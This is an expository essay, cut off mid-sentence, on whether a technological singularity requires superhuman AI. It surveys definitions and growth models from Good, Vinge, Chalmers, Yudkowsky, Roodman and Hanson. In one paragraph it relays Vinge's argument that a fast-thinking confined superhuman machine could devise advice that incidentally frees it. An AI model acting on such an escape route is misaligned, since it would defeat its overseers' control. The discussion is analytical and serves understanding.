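# Does a technological singularity require superhuman AI?

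## What "singularity" means, and three ways AI could be needed for one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by accelerating technological change. Some writers define it as the arrival of minds more capable than any human's, and others as a large and lasting speed-up in growth, like those that farming and industry each set off. Whether a singularity requires superhuman AI depends on the definition. Under the first, it does, unless the superhuman minds belong to enhanced people. Under the second, the question stays open, because human-level machines, partial automation, better-equipped people or historical momentum might also produce the speed-up.

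Later writers trace the idea of a singularity to a remark by John von Neumann that does not mention thinking machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary, recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, because it is one undated sentence, paraphrased by a friend among anecdotes about his tastes and fears. But the same obituary describes von Neumann's work on computers and a theory of automata, so both men had almost certainly thought about machines, yet the remark leaves them out. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and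 took von Neumann to be thinking of "normal progress".

The meanings have multiplied since. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine. Five of them concern growth or change with no particular kind of mind attached:

- technology that grows exponentially or faster;
- technology that speeds up the making of better technology;
- a crisis in a society whose growing interconnection raises its payoffs and its instability together;
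- the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow;
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible.

Two more meanings are about minds. One is an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop. The other is the emergence of superintelligence by any route. The remaining two meanings are a horizon past which prediction fails and a shift to a new form of organisation. Superhuman minds could cause either, but so could other things. Counting the meanings doesn't show how many people use each one, and most people now probably think first of the intelligence explosion.

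Superhuman minds could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate, so machines eventually surpass people without their progress ever speeding up.

Mixing the meanings leads to contradictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2007, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Their strong claims conflict, although their modest claims support one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 assumes that the trend will survive that arrival. The strong horizon claim is that nobody can make such forecasts, and the strong explosion claim is that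 progress would outpace the trend.

### A quantity, its acceleration and a discontinuity

Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by advocates and critics, looked for what all accounts of the singularity share. They settled on acceleration and discontinuity, and considered the two together necessary and sufficient for a text to be about a technological singularity. The accounts differ on what accelerates: computations per second per dollar, the total output of goods and services, or the pace of evolutionary milestones. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, built on their work and made the accelerating quantity a third component. In this version, a singularity claim names a quantity and asserts that its growth will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

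Whether AI is part of the definition depends largely on the choice of quantity. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed measuring technological progress by the amount of coal that society burned, which involves no AI, and in a later essay he put the singularity at about 2025, as Eden and colleagues recount. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, so a singularity in his sense cannot happen without AI. The discontinuity comes when machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control human destiny. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis in this form, chiefly because it assumes such fast growth for so long, but separates it from a family of weaker economic claims that "merit serious consideration". The arguments against an explosion of machine intelligence therefore do not automatically apply to a great speed-up in the economy.

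Amnon Eden, the first editor of the 2012 collection, later added superhuman minds to the definition. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) gives the formula "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence" and explains in a footnote that the earlier definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. Eden's examples do not support this explanation very well. Eden still cites the futurist Alvin Toffler for an account of accelerating output and of a "wave" of change that takes decades. The 2012 collection summarizes that change as the move from factories to knowledge as the main source of wealth, which does not clearly imply superintelligence. Eden presents the formula as a description of forecasts of a singularity by the middle of this century, and it fits those better. Even for those forecasts, the formula requires superhuman minds but not necessarily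 machines, since Eden allows that the minds could be those of people whose intelligence has been amplified by technology.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" is ambiguous too. An economy that grows by 3% every year adds more each year than the year before, so it speeds up in absolute terms, but its growth rate stays the same and it keeps doubling about every 23 years. This is exponential growth, and it can be slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Hyperbolic growth is a much stronger assumption. It means that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

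One equation covers both. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a version of it to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Let $y$ be output and let its growth rate be $s \cdot y^B$, where $s$ is a constant and $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to size. If $B$ is 0, the growth rate is $s$ at every size, and growth is exponential. If $B$ is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. For any $B$ above 0 the solution is

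$$y^{-B} = y_0^{-B} - sBt$$

where $y_0$ is output today and $t$ is the number of years from now. The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at $t = y_0^{-B}/(sB)$, and at that moment $y$ is infinite. Today's growth rate, call it $g$, equals $s \cdot y_0^B$, so the time left simplifies to

$$t_c = \frac{1}{B \cdot g}$$

At 3% growth, $B = 1$ gives 33 years. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data that start in 10,000 BCE, is $B = 0.55$ with a standard error of 0.05, which gives about 61 years. Moving $B$ up or down by two standard errors changes this to 51 or 74 years.

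| Starting from 3% growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 0$ (exponential) | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | never |
| $B = 0.55$ | 19 years | 13 years | 9 years | after 61 years |
| $B = 1$ | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years | after 33 years |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After ten years, output is up by 35%, 39% and 43% respectively, and a couple of recessions could hide those differences.

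(Roodman's full model gives a nearer date, with a median of 2047. The main reason is that the fitted curve implies growth of about 7% for 2019, a year in which world output in the same data grew by just under 3%.)

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects infinite output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, and population soon stopped following the curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

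The equation fails near the date because it treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. Roodman works through an example with four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology), each starting at 1, in an economy that reinvests once a generation. Output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 and keeps growing faster, but it remains finite however long the process runs. Resources can also run out. When Roodman adds a natural endowment that production uses up, the simulated explosion turns into a collapse.

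Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that any positive $B$ produces a date of this kind. They call such points "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. Some economists go further and rule out any model of knowledge that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg seems right to reply that an equation can be a good description of the years before it breaks down. His reply is also a reason not to rely on the date itself, because the equation is least trustworthy as its output approaches infinity.

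Growth can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. In a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, growth can get faster without limit but never reaches infinity at any date. Robin Hanson describes the history of the world economy as a series of separate exponential phases, each much faster than the one before. All of these curves are compatible with an accelerating transition, meaning a change after which the economy or some other stated quantity grows much faster than before.

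### Three levels of machine ability

"AI" has nearly as wide a range of meanings as "singularity". The lowest level is partial automation, in which machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster belongs at this level because it can do almost nothing else. Human-level general AI can do nearly all the work people do, about as well and as cheaply, without surpassing the best people. Superhuman general AI surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though authors differ on how far it has to surpass them. Among the advocates Thorstad quotes, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and David Chalmers requires a gap as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse.

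Speed and numbers make it harder to separate human-level AI from superhuman AI. Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman" and doubted that this was the kind that mattered most, asking whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. His doubt has less force for an economy. A million human-level machines, or a few that each do a year's work in an afternoon, might raise growth a great deal through the quantity of their work, even if the best people could have had all the same thoughts.

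AI can also be defined by its effect on growth rather than its ability. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Output would then double about every three years. This definition gives forecasters a convenient target, but it includes the acceleration and doesn't specify how capable the machines would have to be, which is the point in dispute.

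### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that a singularity requires superhuman AI may be about what the word means. Thorstad's specification includes superhuman machines in the definition of "singularity", so under that definition no fact about growth could count against the claim. If human-level machines made the world economy double every month, a writer using this definition would have to call that growth something else.

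Or the claim may be that growth cannot accelerate that much unless superhuman AI causes it. Evidence bears directly on this claim, and a single working alternative would refute it, so anyone who makes it has to rule out human-level machines, partial automation, enhanced people and every other candidate. It is much easier to argue that superhuman AI would be *enough* to produce a singularity, and that argument can be mistaken for an argument that nothing else would be enough.

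A third possibility is that superhuman AI results from the singularity. Human-level machines might set off the acceleration and, by speeding up research, lead to superhuman AI soon afterwards. Every singularity would then include superhuman AI, but none would have required it. Sandberg similarly complains that the literature often runs together things that are likely to happen in parallel but do not have to. In principle, whether growth took off before or after machines surpassed the best people would show whether superhuman AI was a result or a cause. But the two events might come within months of each other, and annual figures for world output could not show which came first.

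## The view that superhuman intelligence is what makes a singularity

People who think a singularity requires superhuman intelligence have to show that minds better than ours would transform the pace of history and that nothing less would. Most of their writing is about the first point. The second rests largely on a parenthetical remark by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay brought the word "singularity" into wide use.

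### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The standard argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
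2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it designs machines better than people do.
3. If people designed the first such machine, it can design something better than the best they could manage, which means something better than itself.
4. The same holds for the machine it designs and for each successor, so there is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

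Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first three steps are hard to fault, because the word "all" in the definition already covers machine design. The fourth step is weaker because, even if every machine can design a better one, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer. An explosion requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and Good gave little support for this beyond the word "unquestionably".

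The argument also shows only that an ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient, and Good's earlier versions required less of the machine. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion would start with a machine "good enough" to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at this point, by which he meant far faster than anything before in any science.

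The 1962 paper also considers what would happen if machines could never match gifted people. In that case, Good wrote, the main hope of explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely than not that machines had no such ceiling. Still, the man who gave the intelligence explosion its name believed that science might explode without superhuman machines. (His candidates for the job were people of greater genius than any before, so he was still relying on exceptional minds.)

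Good's 1965 paper concentrated on ultraintelligence partly because of cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had seen no point in building a machine that merely equalled a person. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that double the money might buy an ultraintelligent one. This reasoning implies that nobody would stop at human-level machines, but it assumes that they stay expensive. If one cost less than a worker's wages, firms would want millions of them whether or not anything better followed.

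Another reason was Good's guess, in the 1959 lecture, that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. This guess now looks wrong, since computers became useful for translation, chess and search long before they approached human ability in general. Good had partly abandoned it by 1962, when he accepted that machines of limited ability could still transform research and trade.

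### Vinge's alternative: a golden age and then an end of progress

Vinge adopted Good's runaway process and treated superhuman minds as its essential feature. Without superhumanity, Vinge wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He gave no argument for this there and only cited *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*, a 1969 book by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent.

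Stent believed that progress undermines itself. Dickerson and Delbruck, two scientists at the California Institute of Technology, set out his theory in a pair of reviews. Stent thought progress had been speeding up for millennia, but people noticed it only about 200 years ago, when it became visible within a lifetime. He thought progress depended on a "will to power", a drive to control the outside world that children acquire when they grow up in insecurity. Progress makes life more secure, so each generation passes on less of the drive than it inherited. He also expected the sciences to decline. Chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, physics was becoming too expensive and its aims were unclear, and future mathematics might be too difficult for the human brain. Stent expected progress to reach its limit within a few decades. A few driven people would then keep the economy going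 while everyone else enjoyed a life of leisure, which he associated with Polynesia.

Vinge reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his view, if nobody automates the design work behind better computers, hardware will stop improving and the world will be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. If the world was heading this way, he expected the levelling-off to show in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did stall around then, but the amount of computing a dollar buys kept rising.

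Stent also remarked that people become alienated and withdraw when change is too fast for them to adjust to in a single lifetime. This may be the best explanation of "never properly absorbed": human minds can learn and reorganise only so fast, and inventions that arrive faster than that go unused. If so, faster invention isn't enough for a singularity, and the capacity to use inventions has to grow too. Superhuman minds would increase that capacity, but human-level machines might also do so if they could learn the new techniques and run the new factories while people bought the products.

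Dickerson thought that Stent had overlooked the obvious precedent of farming. Farming also freed people from a constant struggle for food, and most of them did not become idle. Their surplus supported full-time craftsmen, and later cities and writing. This is good evidence against the idea that security kills ambition. But Dickerson added that most people in 1700 still lived much as early farmers had, so a society can stay curious and still take thousands of years to make much use of a surplus.

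Even if Stent was right, his book does not support Vinge's claim that without superhuman intelligence we would get a glut of technical riches. By Vinge's own account, Stent called transhuman intelligence a *sufficient* condition for breaking his forecast, so other things might break it too. Such a glut could also include an enormous rise in output, which would already be a singularity on an economic definition.

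### The step from animals to humans

Vinge supported this view mainly by analogy. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to be tested in the world. Humans can simulate the world in their heads to predict the results of different actions, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one that separates humans from animals.

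The analogy does show that a new kind of mind can change the pace of events by orders of magnitude. But it is a single case, and most of the acceleration came long after the new mind appeared. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for MIRI puts humans at the top of the scale of intelligence for the last hundred thousand years, and for nearly all of that time technology changed very slowly by modern standards. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed over recorded history, while techne has grown enormously. The human brain may have been necessary for everything that followed, but the later gains in speed did not require another new kind of brain.

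### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises can be accepted or denied one at a time. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

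1. People will build AI within centuries, barring what Chalmers calls "defeaters".
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that proviso.
4. Unless a defeater intervenes, then, AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

This timetable is much more cautious than Vinge's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. For instance, if the machines turned out to be *incapable* of designing better ones, that would refute a premise rather than count as a defeater.

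Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or that the mind involves processes no machine can copy. Chalmers considers both replies unlikely to be right, but he does not think the matter is entirely settled.

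The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in any obvious way. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming all look extendible. If the first AI came from emulation, fast copies of researchers could help find an extendible method. Denying the premise means holding that humans happen to be at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on the intelligence they can create, which would be quite a coincidence.

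The third premise uses Good's reasoning. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If each system can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount, then enough generations will lead to AI++. This depends on a "proportionality thesis", that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. At a steady 10% per generation, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

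Several of Chalmers's refinements make superhuman general AI look less necessary. An intelligence explosion could in principle start below the human level, with a fairly unintelligent system that could improve itself, although Chalmers knew of no clear example. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, and extends to any other abilities that increase with it. Machines that were superhuman at programming and mediocre at most other things might therefore begin an explosion. Chalmers also counts people with sufficiently powerful brain implants as AI+, so the first superhuman minds could belong to former humans.

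He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that human-level AIs design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. None of the designers becomes more intelligent than a human. The weak point is the assumption that designing chips consists entirely of thinking. If factories need six months for each generation however fast the designers think, the doubling time never falls below six months. Improvement would still be very fast, without requiring superhuman intelligence in Chalmers's sense.

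### Why Yudkowsky keeps the explosion apart from economic growth

Yudkowsky's three schools have different core claims, and their strong claims contradict one another. The accelerating-change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, as it did 500 and 5,000 years ago, and its theory does not need a new kind of mind. The other two schools hold that the decisive event is technology that improves on human intelligence. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, emphasises how strange the results would be. Its strong claim is that nobody can forecast what follows, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level.

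The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky, gives the best causal explanation. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, but technology has done little to improve the brains that produce it. Once it can, smarter minds can build better technology, which can make minds smarter still. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about nine more before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

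Yudkowsky objects to merging this thesis with the others. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* distinguishes formulas for a sharp speed-up in the economy or technology from Good's thesis, which he thinks people have barely tried to formalise. The economic formulas describe people reinvesting output, while Good's thesis is about a mind using its intelligence to improve itself. Either could happen without the other. A machine in a laboratory might become vastly more intelligent before world output changed, and an economy might grow explosively by adding workers without any of them becoming more intelligent.

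This separation weakens the claim of necessity. If an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up are different events, the speed-up may not require superhuman minds even if the explosion does. The closed loop is a feature of self-improving systems in general, and an economy can have one if more output pays for more researchers or better tools make research easier.

### A definition or a claim about causes?

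Several of these writers make superhuman intelligence necessary by definition. In his reply to commentaries on his article, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Because these are definitions, like Thorstad's, they are not evidence about what could make the world economy grow faster.

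Vinge seems to have meant both. "For me" reads like a choice of definition, but he also called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel made a clearer causal claim in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They argued that without a sufficiently advanced AI there would be "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit the pace of research. Their argument supports a weaker conclusion than Vinge's, because the AI they consider necessary, which they call "human-level", has to compete with the best human researchers but not surpass them.

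Do earlier transitions count against the causal claim? Farming and industry changed the pace of history, and the people responsible had ordinary human brains. If the claim is a general law, that no great acceleration can happen without minds superior to those before it, these two cases refute it. (This assumes that they really were accelerations, which most economic historians accept at least for industry.)

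The claim could instead apply only to the next transition. Perhaps human minds were good enough to invent farming and steam engines but have now done most of what they can. Stent tries to show this in his book, but history doesn't settle the question, since each earlier plateau might also have looked like the limit of human ability to people at the time.

Vinge's most defensible reply is that he predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, which was much larger than the Industrial Revolution. The only past event of that size involved a new kind of mind. Farming and industry would then be too small to be counterexamples, but the case would rest on one example. The reply also doesn't settle whether human-level machines could cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, or several times larger.

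### Faster minds and better minds

The answer also depends on what counts as superhuman. Vinge introduced his "weak" form, a human-like mind running at higher speed, when he argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would get through a year of thought in about half a minute of the guards' time, and so would have ample time to devise advice that incidentally set it free. "Strong" superhumanity means a better kind of mind, which Vinge found hard to describe exactly. He expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

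Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the singularity, but his analogy with animals relies on running simulations "at much higher speeds", which sounds more like the weak form. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. The same speed-up can therefore confirm or refute the claim that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence, depending on which writer's definition is used.

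| What drives the speed-up | Superhuman for Vinge? | AI+ for Chalmers? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like minds running 1,000 times faster | yes, weakly | no |
| Millions of human-like minds at normal speed | only if the network "wakes up" as one mind | no, unless they create AI+ |
| Minds of a better design than any human's | yes, strongly | yes |
| People whose brain implants put them above any unaided human | yes | yes |

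The claim is much easier to defend if it includes weak superhumanity, but it is also less interesting. Almost any computer that could do human work could probably do some of it faster, so human-level AI would usually become superhuman in this weak sense as soon as it ran on better hardware. Vinge's position would then differ little from the view that human-level machines are enough for a singularity.

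If only strong superhumanity counts, the claim is substantive, but there is little evidence for it. Vinge's fast-thinking dog may never reach a human insight, but human minds have already produced farming, science and industry, given time. About ten thousand years separate the first farms from the first factories. Minds a thousand times faster could do that much thinking in ten years, although harvests, mining and experiments would not speed up to match. To show that strong superhumanity is necessary, one would have to identify something that the next transition needs and that human-like minds could not discover at any speed or in any number, and Vinge's essay does not do this.

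### What the position has to assume

The view that superhuman AI is necessary, taken as a causal claim about accelerating growth, depends on all of the following premises. The first three rule out alternative causes, and the rest support the claim that superhuman AI could cause such growth.

1. The break in question is so large, or human ability so nearly exhausted, that farming and industry are not precedents for it.
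2. People cannot bring it about with better tools, larger numbers or improved organisation, and neither can enhanced people, whose minds might be superhuman without being AI.
3. Machines at or below the human level cannot bring it about either, even in very large numbers. If speed alone does not count as superhuman, this must also hold for human-like minds that run much faster.
4. People can build human-level AI, and some method of building it can be extended past the best humans.
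5. Each generation of machines can design a sufficiently better one for long enough, so that diminishing returns, which are central to Thorstad's critique, do not stop the process early.
6. Nothing prevents the machines or their owners from using that ability.
7. Greater intelligence in machines leads to faster change outside them, in technology, output or whatever quantity the claim is about.

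## The view that history is already a series of accelerating transitions

Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, although the people behind them were probably no cleverer than their ancestors. If the two are part of a pattern, another transition could be coming whether or not anyone builds superhuman AI. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to find such a pattern, dividing economic history into separate phases of exponential growth.

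### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output covering the last two million years. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated ancient output from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence and start at about ten thousand people. All the early figures are rough, which limits any model that relies on them.

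Hanson calls a period of steady growth a mode. In the simplest version of his model each mode is an exponential curve, and world output is the sum of the curves:

$$Y(t) = a_1 2^{t/D_1} + a_2 2^{t/D_2} + \dots$$

Each $D$ is a mode's doubling time and each $a$ is its size at the start. A fast mode can start so small that it makes no difference for hundreds of thousands of years, then overtake everything else within a few of its own doublings. Roodman points out that this implies the growth behind farming and industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors.

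With four terms, the curve has an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms has a doubling time of 58 years and matches nothing obvious in history. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the industrial transition too abrupt. Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists use for inputs that partly replace one another, called constant elasticity of substitution:

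$$Y = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the output of the old mode, $y$ is the output of the new one, and $a$ controls how suddenly the new mode replaces the old. The growth rate of $Y$ is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights $x^a$ and $y^a$. At $a = 1$ the formula is the plain sum. A large $a$ makes the weights shift quickly, while an $a$ close to 0 can stretch the transition over centuries. Hanson prefers this version, which has three modes, as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum, and an average error of 1.7%.

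| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 doublings by 2000 |

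The value of $a$ is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms. The slow industrial transition also explains why the model's industrial doubling time is 6.3 years even though world output has never doubled that quickly. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote because, in his model, the world was only about halfway from the farming rate to the industrial one.

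To work out what the industrial mode might consist of, Hanson looked for things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. This suggested to him, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. In his account, most fast-growing activities slow down once they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, and only a very few transform it.

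### How well the model fits

Hanson's curves should fit better than a simple hyperbola because they have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has two or three, so their lower average error (1.7% against 10%) isn't decisive. Roodman also complains, in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that hardly anyone in this literature, Hanson included, specifies how the errors should behave if the model is true. Without that, it isn't clear what "fits better" means. Still, Roodman's own results give weak support to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. When he fitted his smooth curve to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was surprisingly high by the curve's standards, with a p-value of about 0.1. He accepts that accelerations may come in bursts.

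Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it had industry becoming the larger part only in about 2060. It still gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, so he concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates. Industry was well under way by 1900, so the impressive 35-fold forecast shows that the model can extend a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

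The preferred version has fit the data poorly since. Its parameters imply that world growth should have risen from under 4% a year in 1950 to about 5.5% in 2020, on its way to 11%. Output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman's figures show that it only doubled. The growth rate also has not climbed as the model requires. Hanson himself later described growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady. The simplest fix is to replace the 6.3-year doubling time for the industrial mode with 15 or 20 years.

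Some economists doubt that growth between transitions is exponential. *Additive Growth*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that total factor productivity (roughly, how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by about the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. In this account, the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, found that a statistical comparison favours this model even if one starts out doubting it. If they are right, history does contain a series of accelerations, but each one fades, because a constant increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Their result is about productivity, not total output, so it doesn't refute Hanson, though it does make "doublings per mode" seem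 a less natural unit.

### The forecast of a next mode

Hanson then estimated how fast the economy would grow if another transition resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the model. The sum of exponentials fits almost as well and gives four values between about three weeks and four years. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he gave a range of one month to four years. His stated confidence also varied. He concluded in the May 2000 revision that a dramatic change within a century is "hard to escape", but wrote in the abstract of a later version that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

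To estimate the date of the next transition, he assumed that each mode lasts until output has grown by about the same factor as in some earlier mode. The next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996 based on hunting and farming, or should come in 2072 based on animal brains. A slightly different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The transition would be quick. In his example, people first notice it in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

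In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson used the observed doubling time of 15 years for industry, which cut his estimate of the speed-up from farming to industry to about 60-fold. He counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so a new transition was either "already overdue" or, by comparison with brains, due around 2075. He expected the economy to double every week to every month afterwards.

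These figures don't quite fit together. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. A range of a week to a month requires a starting point of about six years, as in the older paper. The date is also inconsistent, since six more doublings at 15 years each would last until nearly 2100. Hanson seems to have reported the observed rate but forecast with the fitted one, which the world economy has never reached. Correcting this makes the forecast slower, but an economy that doubles every three months still grows sixteenfold in a year.

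Hanson also tried to test his model against archaeology in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. He argued that the change from hunting to farming should have built up gradually from about 100,000 years ago, rather than happening in a sudden creative revolution 50,000 years ago, as many had thought. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. Both finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't help to choose between Hanson's model and Roodman's, because a smooth hyperbolic acceleration also predicts a gradual build-up.

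### When a series of modes has a finite end

A series of ever faster modes may or may not reach infinity at a definite date, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. Suppose that every mode lasts $n$ doublings and is $k$ times faster than the one before, and that output now doubles every $D$ years. The next mode has a doubling time of $D/k$ and lasts $nD/k$ years. The one after it lasts $nD/k^2$ years, and so on. All the modes after the present one therefore take

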